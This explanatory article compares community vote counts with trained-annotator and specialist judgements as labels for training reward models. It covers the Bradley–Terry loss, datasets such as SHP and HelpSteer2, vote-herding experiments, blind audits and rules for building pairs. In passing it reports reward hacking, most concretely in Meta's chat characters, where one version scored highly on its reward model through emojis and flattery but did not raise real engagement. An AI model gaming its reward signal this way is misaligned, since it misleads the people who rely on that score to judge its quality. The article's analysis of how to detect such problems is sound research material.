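# Community votes and expert judgements as training labels for reward models

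## What a reward model learns from, and the two kinds of label

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score that should reflect how good people would judge the response to be. Some researchers call it a preference model. Developers use it to train and steer language models. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers, which is much easier than writing a good one themselves. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as one of the main reasons training on preferences works.

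The simplest use of the score is best-of-N. The policy (the language model the scores are meant to improve) writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy unchanged, while reinforcement learning uses the scores to train it. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the reward for each response is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the above-average responses more likely and the others less likely, and a penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from the starting model.

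In both uses the score replaces a human's judgement, so errors in the score affect the output. If a reward model scores long answers too highly, best-of-N will keep returning long answers, and reinforcement learning will train the policy to write them. Researchers call the second outcome reward hacking.

Earlier text generators had the same problem. In the 2010s, researchers rewarded them for sharing words with a reference text, and got clumsy text that scored well. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces the development of the present method from there. Christiano and colleagues trained systems on human feedback in games and robotics in 2017, and Leike and colleagues proposed dedicated reward models to capture human preferences in 2018. Stiennon and colleagues applied the idea to summaries in 2020, and OpenAI's InstructGPT followed in 2022. Labels were expensive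 throughout. In 2021, Askell and colleagues proposed a cheap first round of training on votes from public forums, which is now known as preference pre-training.

### From a preference pair to a score

The raw material is the preference pair: two responses to the same prompt, one of them marked as preferred. To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, the one that would have predicted the next word, with a layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. At the start that number means nothing. Training gives it a meaning by way of a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The formula assumes that every item has a hidden strength p, greater than zero, and that a judge prefers A to B with probability

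> P(A over B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

A strength has to be positive, and a score should be free to take any value, so Lambert writes the strength as e^r, where r is the score. Dividing above and below by e^r(A) then gives

> P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

which depends only on the difference between the two scores. The Bradley–Terry loss for a pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the marked response:

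> loss = −log P(preferred over rejected)

Training adjusts the model to make the average of this loss over all pairs as small as possible.

If the reward model scores response A at 2.5 and response B at 1.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 0.73. The model therefore predicts a 73% probability that a judge would prefer A. The loss is 0.31 if the label marks A and 1.31 if it marks B. (With equal scores, the prediction would be 50% and the loss 0.69 for either label.) A label for A widens the gap between the scores, and a label for B narrows it. The size of the adjustment is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the outcome that did not happen, so a label for B (0.73) changes the gap more than a label for A (0.27). If the training set holds many such pairs and the label favours the A-like response in 73 out of every 100, the adjustments cancel at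 a difference of 1, and the scores settle there.

The gap between two scores estimates how often the judges who supplied the labels would prefer one response to the other. The same model trained on the same texts, but with labels from different judges, will give different scores. The basic loss does not include who gave each label, how sure they were, or what they were looking for.

Under the formula, adding the same constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change any prediction, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A response that scores 4 on one prompt therefore isn't necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another. Being preferred also means only that a response is better than the one it was compared with. As Lambert notes, both may be wrong, and the model can still learn from the pair.

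### Votes

A vote-derived label is a preference inferred from the votes that two posts received on a public site. The Stanford Human Preferences set (SHP), which Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues at Stanford built from Reddit, holds 385,563 labelled pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, Reddit's topic communities. The prompt is a post, usually a question, and the responses are two comments under it. The preferred comment is the one with the higher score (upvotes minus downvotes, plus one), provided that it was not posted before the other. Four subreddits, on engineering, cooking, baking and changing people's minds, supply just over half of the pairs.

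In one pair, a cook wants to separate ten pounds of raspberries down to the individual seeds. One commenter suggests an enzyme that dissolves the tissue between them. Another explains that raspberry stains fade within weeks, and hopes that an unnamed woman gets nice photos of her dress before they do. The enzyme comment reached a score of 340, and the comment about stains, posted two seconds earlier, reached 166. The label prefers the enzyme comment, which is surely right, but the other comment still got a high score without helping with the raspberries.

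A reader can vote for a comment because of its task quality (how well it does what the prompt asks) or its audience appeal (how much it pleases readers), and the vote count doesn't separate the two. Stanford warns in its description of the dataset that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one.

Votes are attractive as labels because there are so many of them. The successor set, *SHP-2* (Ethayarajh and colleagues, Stanford NLP, 2023), adds Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. It contains 4.8 million pairs from 129 subject areas, 70 on Reddit and 59 on Stack Exchange. *WorldPM* (Wang and colleagues) draws about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange alone. In one *SHP-2* pair from Stack Exchange, about whether to tell an author that you reviewed their paper, the answers have scores of 5 and 2. The plain Bradley–Terry loss gives this pair the same weight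 as one with scores of 340 and 166.

### Trained annotators and specialists

A curated expert label is a preference mark that somebody makes on purpose, under instructions and quality checks. One example is *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), from the chip maker Nvidia. About 1,000 annotators in the United States, engaged through the contractor Scale AI, followed written guidelines to rate two responses to each of 10,681 prompts. Language models had written 94% of the responses.

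These were ratings of single responses on a five-point scale, and the reward models in that paper learned to predict the ratings, without the Bradley–Terry loss. Marking the response with the higher helpfulness rating as preferred, and dropping ties, turns the ratings into 7,221 training pairs. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) later published the annotators' direct comparisons of the two responses for Bradley–Terry training. It kept 7,118 pairs after filtering, less than a fiftieth as many as SHP has.

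Such sets stay small because they are expensive. Lambert estimates that collecting human preferences properly costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions, and considers a contract of about $500,000 small. He also names the HelpSteer series as the largest recent human preference sets released for language models. Many teams avoid the expense by having another language model assign the labels.

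An "expert" can be a trained annotator or a specialist with knowledge of the domain, and the difference matters to anyone buying labels. The HelpSteer2 annotators were good at annotating. They followed guidelines, and reviewers checked their work, but they were not specialists in the subjects of the responses. Wang and colleagues say they filtered out prompts containing program code because the annotators lacked expertise in coding, and they removed non-English prompts for the same reason. A trained annotator can see that an answer ignores half of the question or contradicts itself. Judging whether the dose in a medical answer is safe requires a specialist such as a physician, and judging code requires a programmer. But a specialist without training in the guidelines may be a poor annotator who checks facts strictly and rates everything else inconsistently.

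The HelpSteer2 results are therefore evidence about trained annotators on general prompts, after the removal of prompts those annotators could not judge. They do not show what physicians' or engineers' labels are worth. Community votes can include expert judgements. Some people who vote on a physics forum are physicists, but their votes count no more than anyone else's, and the total does not show how many physicists voted.

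### Four differences at once

A vote set and an expert set usually differ in who judged the responses, how many pairs there are, how many domains they cover, and whether people or models wrote the responses. If a model trained on one set does better than a model trained on the other, any of these differences could be the reason.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter language model separately on each of 14 preference datasets and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. They used DPO, which adjusts the policy directly on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, so the averages below are scores for policies. HelpSteer is the smaller forerunner of HelpSteer2.

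| | SHP-2 | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Reddit and Stack Exchange readers, by voting | About 200 paid annotators |
| Pairs in training | 500,000 | 9,270 |
| Domains | Drawn from 129 subject areas | Business tasks such as summarising and extracting from documents |
| Who wrote the responses | People | One language model |
| Policy's average score | 56.9 | 58.0 |

The model scored 56.8 before this training, so the votes barely changed its average, while the paid labels raised it by a little over a point with about a fiftieth as much data. Annotators may judge better than crowds. A language model may also gain more from comparing responses that resemble its own than from comparing Reddit comments, or the business tasks may be closer to the benchmarks. The table is consistent with all three explanations, and which data to buy depends on which is correct.

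Dataset size alone can produce a gap as large as the 1.1 points between the table's two columns. In another experiment, Ivison and colleagues cut several of their datasets to 60,908 pairs to save computation. For a separate Stack Exchange set, this reduction from 500,000 pairs lowered the policy's average from 57.8 to 56.7, although the site, the voters and the human authorship stayed the same. Chance may also account for part of a gap this small.

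Some experiments hold more of the four constant. *WorldPM* trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, the model reached 84.4% with Stack Exchange pairs, 77.0% with Reddit pairs and 69.0% with Quora pairs. People wrote the answers on all three sites and the number of pairs was equal, so neither factor can explain the 15-point spread. It must come from the voters, the topics or the way each site collects and displays votes, and the experiment does not separate these. The result does show that votes from different sites should not be treated as interchangeable training data.

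*HelpSteer2-Preference* comes closest to a clean design, although it studied a different choice, between Bradley–Terry training and training on ratings. Wang and colleagues used the same prompts and responses for both methods, so that the texts could not account for any difference in results. The best models scored almost the same on RewardBench, 93.0 for training on ratings and 92.7 for Bradley–Terry training from scratch.

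The same design would work for comparing votes with annotators. Researchers would give annotators pairs of forum comments with the vote counts hidden, then train one reward model on the annotators' labels and another on labels derived from the votes. The two training sets would differ only in who judged the comments. But the experiment would test both kinds of label on comments written by people, while a reward model in use scores text written by a language model.

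## Checking whether votes measure the quality you want

A vote total mixes task quality with audience appeal. A team that wants to train on votes therefore needs to know what else affects the total, and then to check on a sample of its own data how often the popular answer is also the good one.

### A simple model of a vote total

Suppose that N people see a post while they can vote on it. This number is the post's exposure. If each of them upvotes it with probability p, then

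> expected upvotes = N × p

N, the number of readers who see a post, depends on when the writer posted, how busy the thread was and where the site placed the post on the page. The probability p that a reader votes for it depends on task quality and on audience appeal, which includes humour, agreement with what readers already think, and sympathy. Early comments often do well, mainly because they have more time to collect readers, which raises N rather than p.

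In an example where all the numbers are invented, somebody asks why their bread comes out dense. One reply correctly explains that the dough needed longer to rise and describes how to test it with a finger, but it is dull. A second reply makes a good joke about bricks and mentions only that the yeast might be old. The first 1,000 readers see both replies. The site then moves the leading reply to the top, and half of the next 2,000 readers stop before they reach the other.

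| Invented numbers | Correct but dull | Witty but incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Upvotes for quality, per 100 readers | 3 | 1 |
| Upvotes for appeal, per 100 readers | 1 | 5 |
| Probability of an upvote (p) | 4% | 6% |
| Upvotes from the first 1,000 readers | 40 | 60 |
| Later readers who see the reply | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Final upvotes | 80 | 180 |

The vote-derived label marks the joke as the better answer. If all 3,000 readers had seen both replies, the joke would still have won, but by a smaller margin of 180 votes to 120. The Stanford set's rule that the preferred comment must not be the earlier one therefore deals with only part of the problem, because it limits one advantage in exposure but does nothing about appeal. Nobody can separate exposure from appeal using the vote total alone, since 180 upvotes could come from 3,000 readers if 6% upvoted or from 18,000 if 1% did.

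Exposure and appeal also do different kinds of damage to a reward model, which sees only the text. If one writer happened to be awake when the question went up and the other was asleep, the text contains no trace of this. The resulting label errors fall on good and bad answers alike. Over many pairs they pull the model's scores closer together, but they mostly leave the order intact. A joke, on the other hand, is in the text. If jokes beat explanations in pair after pair, the model will learn to score jokes highly, and a larger vote set will only teach it this more reliably. (Exposure becomes learnable too if it goes with something in the text. If early commenters tend to write short comments, a model trained on uncorrected totals may learn to like short comments.)

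When few people vote, chance also affects the scores. One Stack Exchange pair in the previous section had scores of 5 and 2. If those scores came from seven upvotes, and each voter had chosen between the answers by tossing a coin, a split of 5 to 2 or wider would still happen 45% of the time. Totals this small are normal. Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015), in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, found that at least half of the Reddit posts they followed ended with a score of 2 or less, and they estimated that only about 0.25% of daily visitors vote on what they see. Coin tosses could not plausibly produce the raspberry pair's scores of 340 and 166. But this assumes that voters decide independently, and there is good experimental evidence that they don't.

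### Votes that follow earlier votes

Readers can usually see a post's score before they vote. A high score might make them like the post more, or just draw their attention to it. Comparing high-scoring and low-scoring posts cannot show whether the score has these effects, since the high-scoring posts may simply be better. Researchers can find out by giving posts early votes at random and seeing how later readers respond.

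*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested how an early vote on a news site comment affects later votes. MIT News reports that the experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments, including an untouched control group. The researchers gave some new comments one artificial upvote and others one artificial downvote. The upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to rate the comment positively, and it raised final ratings by 25% on average. The downvote attracted some further downvotes, but it also prompted other readers to correct it with upvotes, and the two effects cancelled out.

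The upward herding varied by topic. According to MIT News, it appeared in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in comments on economics, information technology, "fun" or general news. The coverage includes no explanation for the difference. This variation is a reason not to assume that the 25% figure applies to other sites or subjects.

Taylor, one of the three researchers, concludes in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013) that a high rating does not necessarily mean high quality. He also describes how the team tried to determine whether the artificial votes had changed readers' opinions or changed which readers voted. The artificial votes increased turnout, but the researchers found little sign that these votes attracted a different type of voter, and the share of upvotes changed within groups of users. They concluded that a change of opinion was at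 least part of the effect.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran similar experiments on Reddit. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post on the site and randomly chose to upvote it, downvote it or leave it alone. It cast any vote after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later, the program read the final score, and the researchers removed their own vote from it. A second experiment did the same with new comments under fast-rising posts.

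| | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the experiment | 93,019 | 96,486 |
| Change in average final score after one upvote | +11.02% | No significant change |
| Change in average final score after one downvote | −5.15% | −37.4% |

(The table above uses the comment count from the paper's methods section. The introduction gives a larger count, 128,316.) Most comments never receive a vote and a few receive thousands, so a small number of very popular items can account for much of an effect on the average. One upvote made a post 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000, and one downvote made a comment 46.6% less likely to reach that score. An upvote did not significantly change the average comment score, but tests on the whole distribution of scores did detect a shift.

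The two experiments' results for comments seem to contradict each other. In the first, an added upvote led to more upvotes while later votes cancelled out an added downvote, but on Reddit the lasting effect came from downvotes. The results probably differ because the sites arranged their pages differently. Glenski and Weninger point out that the earlier site listed comments by time, so an extra vote changed a comment's score but not its place. A reader who thought a downvote unfair could still find the comment and upvote it. Reddit orders comments by their votes and, at the time, showed only the top 200 by default, so in a large thread a single downvote could remove a comment from view before anyone could counter it. An upvote moves a post up the page, and Glenski and Weninger attribute the resulting increase in posts' scores largely to visibility. In the simple model, votes changed p on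 the first site and mostly N on Reddit.

The comment results bear most directly on reward models, because the Reddit pairs in the Stanford sets are pairs of comments. Suppose two comments would each average a score of 20 without interference. By the Reddit estimate, one early downvote lowers the average for one of them to about 12.5, and the label will then usually favour the other. If early voters are a random sample, this noise mostly cancels. But a joke takes a few seconds to read and a careful explanation takes minutes, so the joke may collect the first upvotes, and later votes would then enlarge its lead. The margin between two totals is also weaker evidence than it looks, because earlier votes influence later ones, so 340 votes are not 340 separate opinions.

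Asking voters what influenced them wouldn't help much. Glenski and Weninger mention a survey in which Reddit users said social influence had little effect on their votes.

### Do specialists side with the votes?

Herding experiments show that vote totals move for reasons other than quality, but they don't measure how often the popular answer is the worse one. Measuring that requires someone who knows the subject to read both answers. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) had specialists do this in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*. They collected questions and answers posted between July and December 2021 on two subreddits, one for simple explanations and one for questions to historians. They hired 13 people through a freelancing site, each with at least a bachelor's degree in one of seven domains and work experience in it. Each specialist read a question with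 two answers, chose the better one, said whether the choice was difficult, and wrote a paragraph of reasons. This took 15 to 30 minutes per question.

In 65 of the pairs people had written both answers, and one answer had many upvotes while the other had fewer.

| Domain | Specialists | Pairs | Choices that matched the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 3 | 5 | 80% |
| Biology | 3 | 10 | 76.7% |
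| Chemistry | 1 | 10 | 70% |
| Economics | 2 | 10 | 60% |
| Law | 1 | 10 | 60% |
| Physics | 2 | 10 | 50% |
| Technology and computing | 1 | 10 | 40% |
| Average of the seven domains | | 65 | 62.4% |

Random guessing would have matched the votes half the time. Xu and colleagues had included these pairs partly as a sanity check, expecting specialists to prefer the popular answers, and they did, but not by much. If the 65 pairs are treated as a simple random sample, the margin of error on 62.4% is about 12 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from just above chance to nearly three in four. In a domain with ten pairs, the margin is around 30 points. The table therefore doesn't show that votes work in biology and fail in computing, since a different ten questions could easily have reversed the order.

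Specialists also disagree with one another. When two or three of them judged the same pair of answers, any two agreed about 80% of the time, including on pairs in which a language model wrote one of the answers. Votes could therefore hardly have matched individual specialists much more than 80% of the time, and their 62.4% agreement is a little under halfway from chance to that level. Simply choosing the longer answer did about as well as the votes, matching the specialists 68% of the time over 129 of the study's pairs, which also included some with an answer written by a language model.

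Xu and colleagues analysed the specialists' reasons only for the other 75 pairs, which set a popular human answer against one by GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. They coded 50 of the specialists' explanations and, for comparison, 50 by crowdworkers who had judged answers by WebGPT, another OpenAI system. The specialists cited factuality 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. One specialist, for example, marked down an answer for wrongly claiming that blood thinners break up clots. Completeness decided the choice 12 times for specialists and 6 times for crowdworkers, who more often chose an answer for being concise or specific.

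These counts fit the worry about votes, but they are indirect evidence. Unlike Reddit voters, the crowdworkers were paid and had source documents to consult. They also judged different questions from the specialists. The counts don't show why specialists rejected the popular answer in the human pairs, which would be the most useful thing to know when choosing labels.

In one result that favours the voters, ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor for both groups, and equally common in each. Beginners need to be able to follow an explanation written for them, and a beginner's vote may be better evidence of that than a physicist's opinion. Two physics specialists disagreed over such a case, an answer about loudspeakers that compared sound to ocean waves. One rejected it because ocean waves are transverse and sound waves are longitudinal, while the other chose it because the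 picture made the idea easy to grasp. Both had read the answer correctly but wanted different things from it, and a team collecting labels has to decide which of the two its reward model should learn.

### When appeal is the task

In fiction, quality is hard to distinguish from appeal. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built a set of vote-labelled story pairs from a subreddit where people write short stories in response to prompts, then read 50 of the pairs to see what the winners had in common. Many winners had an unexpected twist, a punchline or clever wordplay. In one, a tyrant queen wins over her opponents with absurd politeness instead of war. The losing stories often felt dry or confusing, like a science-fiction story with too many characters and a shifting point of view. Some had grammatical errors or were incoherent, but these flaws did not generally distinguish losers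 from winners.

This reading was informal, as Fein and colleagues report no counts and do not mention hiding the results from themselves while they read. Still, the pattern is believable, and it is not obviously a fault in the votes. A comic story that makes a reader laugh has done what it was meant to do. Someone could reasonably use these labels as they are to train a model to amuse people, but not to train one to edit manuscripts, because the voters seem to have given little weight to grammar. Fein and colleagues also had 46 crowdworkers compare machine-written stories that their reward model had ranked best and worst, and report that the crowdworkers' preferences were in line with the model's rankings. That is a useful check on whether what the model learned carries over to new stories. But the crowdworkers were lay readers too, so their agreement is no evidence of what an editor would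 think. Fein and colleagues cite 1982 research by Amabile in which expert writers largely agreed on how to rank poetry and prose, which suggests that an editor's standard does exist.

Meta has gone furthest in treating appeal as the goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained the language models behind the chat characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. These characters are meant to be good company. The team measured engagement by roughly how regularly people used the characters ("breadth") and how much each user used them ("depth"). It tested each new model for seven days on randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 improved engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

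The company wanted this product to be engaging, so labels that captured appeal were the right ones for its purpose, even if readers reward charm over accuracy. These tests don't measure whether more engagement is good for users.

Meta's methods complicate the defence of votes, however. Its main reward came from trained annotators, who compared pairs of responses for how engaging they were, rather than from votes. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict users' own reactions, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation, but concluded that reinforcement learning should not optimise these predictions directly. Users tended to skip the thumbs-up when a character asked a clarifying question and give it for the concrete answer afterwards, so a model of thumbs-up learned to prefer long answers over sensible clarifying questions. People also tended to react at the end of a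 chat, where thanks and flattery are common. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed so much between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, that a model could score well by recognising the kind of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply. The team kept two of these predictions as extra scores for selecting training examples.

Even a team that wants to measure appeal can get a distorted measure of it from clicks. People click at particular moments for reasons to do with the whole conversation, but each click is treated as a rating of one message. Forum votes can also distort appeal, because they come only from people who saw the post and chose to vote, and these people may be quite different from the product's intended users.

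Second, the reward model trained on user conversations rated the twelfth version's responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range of 50% to 65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, rated them higher only 43.7% of the time. When real users got the new version, breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. This was reward hacking, and one symptom was a surge in emojis. Meta could detect it because it could test against user behaviour, the real target. A team with only vote labels would have taken the 70.7% as evidence of a large improvement.

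The model also got worse at other skills. The last version before launch scored 50.5% on a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, against 68.0% for the Llama model it started from, and 66.6% against 86.0% on a set of short programming tasks. General knowledge fell less, from 83.6% to 79.5%. The training differed from Llama's in several ways, so the engagement reward may not have caused all of the loss. The loss may not matter for a chat character, but it would for a general assistant, and vote sets that mix jokes, stories, advice and engineering questions are mostly bought for general assistants.

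### A blind audit

Published agreement rates will rarely fit a team's own data, and the best comparison above rests on 65 pairs. The team can repeat that comparison on its own vote pairs, using specialists who cannot see the votes. A few hundred pairs are enough to be useful.

The team starts by writing down the standard in one or two sentences, because specialists who have to guess at it will each apply their own. For medical pairs, "Which answer would you rather a patient relied on?" and "Which answer would a patient understand better?" are both reasonable instructions, but they will produce different results. The team then applies its planned training filters and draws pairs at random from each domain. It takes only one pair from each thread, because a popular thread can supply dozens of pairs that share the same few comments and so aren't independent evidence.

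The specialists see each question with its two answers in random order, without scores, names or posting times. Someone also has to remove passages that reveal the votes, such as a later edit thanking readers for upvotes. For each pair, the specialist picks the better answer, notes whether the choice was close, and ticks the main reason from a short list: factual error, omission, lack of clarity, irrelevance or tone. Xu and colleagues' specialists needed 15 to 30 minutes per pair, so 200 pairs would take 50 to 100 hours at that rate. The total may be lower because ticking a reason is quicker than writing a paragraph.

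The result is the share of pairs, a, in which the specialist chose the answer with more votes. For n pairs, the usual 95% margin of error is

> margin = 1.96 × √(a × (1 − a) / n)

With agreement of 65%, the margin shrinks as follows:

| Pairs judged | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±30 |
| 50 | ±13 |
| 100 | ±9 |
| 200 | ±7 |
| 400 | ±5 |

The margin applies to each domain separately. Three hundred pairs spread over six domains leave 50 in each, enough to spot a domain where the votes are very good or worthless but too few to distinguish much between those extremes. Auditing the two or three most important domains with 100 to 200 pairs each is usually better.

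At least two specialists should judge a good part of the pairs independently, as the agreement between them is the yardstick for the votes. Some of the gap between votes and specialists is the specialists' own inconsistency, and simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much. Suppose each pair has one truly better answer, each specialist finds it with probability s, and their mistakes are independent. Two specialists then agree with probability s² + (1 − s)². If they agree 80% of the time, s is about 0.89. If the votes are right with probability v, and their mistakes are independent of the specialists', votes and specialist agree with probability

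> a = v × s + (1 − v) × (1 − s)

Using the 62.4% from Xu and colleagues, v is about 0.66, slightly higher than the raw figure. The assumption that one answer is truly better is open to doubt, and Xu and colleagues reject it. They think specialists disagree because they value different things, as with the ocean waves, rather than because one of them is mistaken. On their view, the 62.4% needs no correction and can be compared directly with the 80%.

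It also helps to recompute the agreement on only the pairs where the specialists were unanimous. Nie and colleagues tested a reward model before and after training. Its accuracy stayed at 59.0% on test pairs labelled by a single annotator, but rose from 66.8% to 70.9% on pairs where three annotators agreed. The single labels were too noisy to show the improvement. Unanimous pairs are also easier, though, so a team should report both figures.

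The team then decides separately for each domain whether to use the votes. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that specialists agree with each other 82% of the time in both cooking and medicine. They agree with the votes in 76% of 200 pairs in cooking, give or take 6 points, and in 54% in medicine, give or take 7. The cooking votes match a specialist's judgement almost as often as another specialist would, so the team can use them. The medical votes are indistinguishable from coin tosses by the team's chosen standard, so the team should leave them out or have specialists label the pairs. Most domains will probably fall between these two.

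When specialists disagree with the votes, their reasons matter more than how often they disagree. If the disagreements have no common thread, the errors will largely cancel in training, and a domain with 65% agreement may still be worth including if it supplies enough pairs. If the specialists keep rejecting popular answers for the same reason, the errors won't cancel. For example, suppose a set has 80% agreement, and in most of the remaining 20% voters preferred a confident answer that leaves out a safety warning. Training on that set will teach a reward model to prefer such answers, so the noisier set with 65% agreement would be safer to use.

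## Turning votes into preference pairs

Most posts on a voting site cannot be used in a preference pair. A pair needs two replies to the same prompt with different vote totals. Wang and colleagues, who built the WorldPM set, found that the majority of Stack Exchange questions have only one reply and that many replies have no upvotes. For the remaining posts, a team has to decide which communities to use, how many votes to require, how far apart two totals must be, and how to handle posting time and length. Stricter rules usually give cleaner labels but fewer pairs.

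Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic turned votes from Stack Exchange and Reddit into training pairs in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). The table compares their Stack Exchange rules with those used for three later datasets.

| | Anthropic's Stack Exchange pairs | SHP | WorldPM | LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum votes | None stated | Score of 10 for the post, 2 for each comment | None stated | 10 upvotes for each story |
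| Margin | Different scores after rounding | Any difference | Any difference | A quarter of the winner's upvotes |
| Posting time | No rule stated | Winner not posted first | No rule stated | Winner posted later |
| Length | No balancing stated | No balancing stated | No balancing stated | Balanced |
| Training pairs | 5.8 million | 348,718 | About 15 million | 43,827 |

### Choosing communities and cleaning the text

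Stanford researchers chose the 18 subreddits in SHP by four criteria. Each had at least 100,000 subscribers, its posts usually asked a question or gave an instruction, its readers valued replies for being helpful, and the replies had to have some objective basis beyond personal experience. Askell and colleagues drew up a list of 50 subreddits that they believed had the best data. Their list includes subreddits for personal finance, questions to historians, and idle thoughts people have in the shower. People probably upvote a shower thought because it amuses them and may upvote pension advice because it is useful, but the reward model gets both votes as the same kind of label. A blind audit of a few hundred pairs would be a better way to choose the subreddits.

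Askell and colleagues also left out a subreddit where people ask whether they behaved badly, because its posts overlapped with a set of moral judgements they used later in the project. Any team should leave out communities that supply one of its benchmarks, because otherwise the reward model may train on the test questions.

The choice of threads within a community matters too. Reddit made it hard to retrieve more than the top 1,000 posts in a subreddit, so Stanford started from those and searched for the 25 posts most similar to each. This gave up to 7,500 threads per subreddit, all popular or similar to a popular one. A reward model trained on them therefore gets few examples of obscure questions with few readers.

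Some posts have to be removed because readers may be voting on the writer rather than the text. Stanford removed comments by moderators, deleted users and the person who asked the question, and Askell and colleagues removed comments by bots. In the Reddit pairs, Askell and colleagues put an alias for the author before each comment. If a person keeps the same alias across threads, a model could learn to recognise popular contributors, so leaving names out is safer.

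Edits that thank readers for upvotes have to be removed from the training pairs as well as the audit, or a model could learn that such thanks indicate quality. Stanford excluded edited posts, but its listed rules do not cover edited comments.

A reward model can process only a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words) at once. If software cuts off the end of a comment to fit that limit, the label still refers to the whole comment. When a pair is too long, Stanford recommends shortening the question but never the comments, and skipping the pair if that isn't enough. Fein and colleagues dropped stories of more than 2,048 tokens and stories of fewer than 50 words, which they considered too short to represent fiction.

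Busy threads can also dominate a training set. Stanford collected up to 50 comments per thread, which can form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, with each comment appearing in as many as 49. A model can then memorise individual comments instead of learning what makes a comment good. Stanford therefore advises capping the pairs per thread and training for only a few passes over the data, perhaps just one. Askell et al. and Wang et al. avoided the problem by sampling two replies per question.

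### How many votes are enough

Requiring a minimum number of votes excludes totals that reflect the opinions of only two or three people. Fein and colleagues could set the minimum at 10 because the writing subreddit had more than a million stories. The same minimum would remove most of the data from Stack Exchange, where most replies get fewer than 10 upvotes.

A strict vote minimum for both replies in a pair excludes the replies that readers ignored or voted down. If the minimum is 10 upvotes, even the rejected reply is fairly popular. The model learns to tell good replies from slightly better ones, but in use it will also have to score bad ones. A team could apply the minimum only to the preferred reply, which keeps unpopular replies as rejected examples. A total of zero can also mean that nobody saw the reply, so this works best with a rule on posting time.

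The next decision is how far apart the two totals must be. Suppose that readers like two answers equally and that each of 24 voters picks one of them by tossing a coin. The probability that the first answer gets 14 or more of the votes is

> P(14 or more out of 24) = [C(24,14) + C(24,15) + … + C(24,24)] / 2^24 = 0.27

where C(24,k) is the number of ways to choose the k voters who picked the first answer. A lead of 14 to 10 or wider for that particular answer therefore arises by luck 27% of the time. (A lead that wide for either answer arises twice as often, 54% of the time.) With 240 voters, the probability that the first answer leads by 140 to 100 or more is only 0.6%. The ratio between the totals is 1.4 in both cases, but ten times as many votes make the lead far better evidence. The 27% is not the probability that the label is wrong. It is how often such a lead would appear if there were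 no difference to find.

Neither a fixed ratio nor a fixed difference captures this. A measure that does is

> z = (a − b) / √(a + b)

where a and b are the two totals. If voters toss coins, the difference between the totals typically comes to about the square root of their sum, so z counts how many times larger than typical the observed difference is. It is 0.8 for 14 to 10 and 2.6 for 140 to 100. A team that wanted a z of at least 2 would need a split of 17 to 7 among 24 voters, but only 136 to 104 among 240. None of the four recipes uses this measure. The next table applies their rules, and a stricter one that Stanford suggests for training, to five invented pairs without downvotes.

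| Upvotes | Probability of such a lead by luck | Any difference | Rounded logarithm | Minimum of 10 and a quarter margin | One score at least double the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 50% | Keep | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| 14 and 10 | 27% | Keep | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| 104 and 100 | 42% | Keep | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| 140 and 100 | 0.6% | Keep | Drop | Keep | Drop |
| 30 and 10 | 0.1% | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |

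The rounded logarithm is the rule of Askell and colleagues for Stack Exchange. They gave each answer a score of

> log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number

and sampled two answers with different scores. An answer with a negative total got −1. The logarithm makes each doubling of the votes worth about one point, which is sensible if the hundredth vote says less about an answer than the second. But rounding creates arbitrary borders. Answers with 5 to 10 upvotes score 3, those with 11 to 21 score 4, and those with 90 to 180 score 7. A pair with 11 and 10 upvotes can therefore enter the training set, while a pair with 180 and 90 counts as a tie. As a filter against luck, this is nearly the wrong way round. Askell and colleagues present the formula as a way of ranking answers, not as a noise filter, and a team that copies it should add a margin rule of its own.

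They also added one point if the person who asked the question had accepted the answer. Wang and colleagues instead added one upvote. The two bonuses have the same effect on an answer without upvotes. For an answer with 40 upvotes, the extra point is equivalent to about 41 more upvotes, so the first method gives the questioner far more influence. That may be reasonable, because the questioner may have tried the answer and seen whether it worked. But the questioner is also the only person in the thread known to have needed help with the subject, and so may be less able to judge the answer. The bonus makes more sense for a programming error, where the questioner can test the fix, than for a question about tax law.

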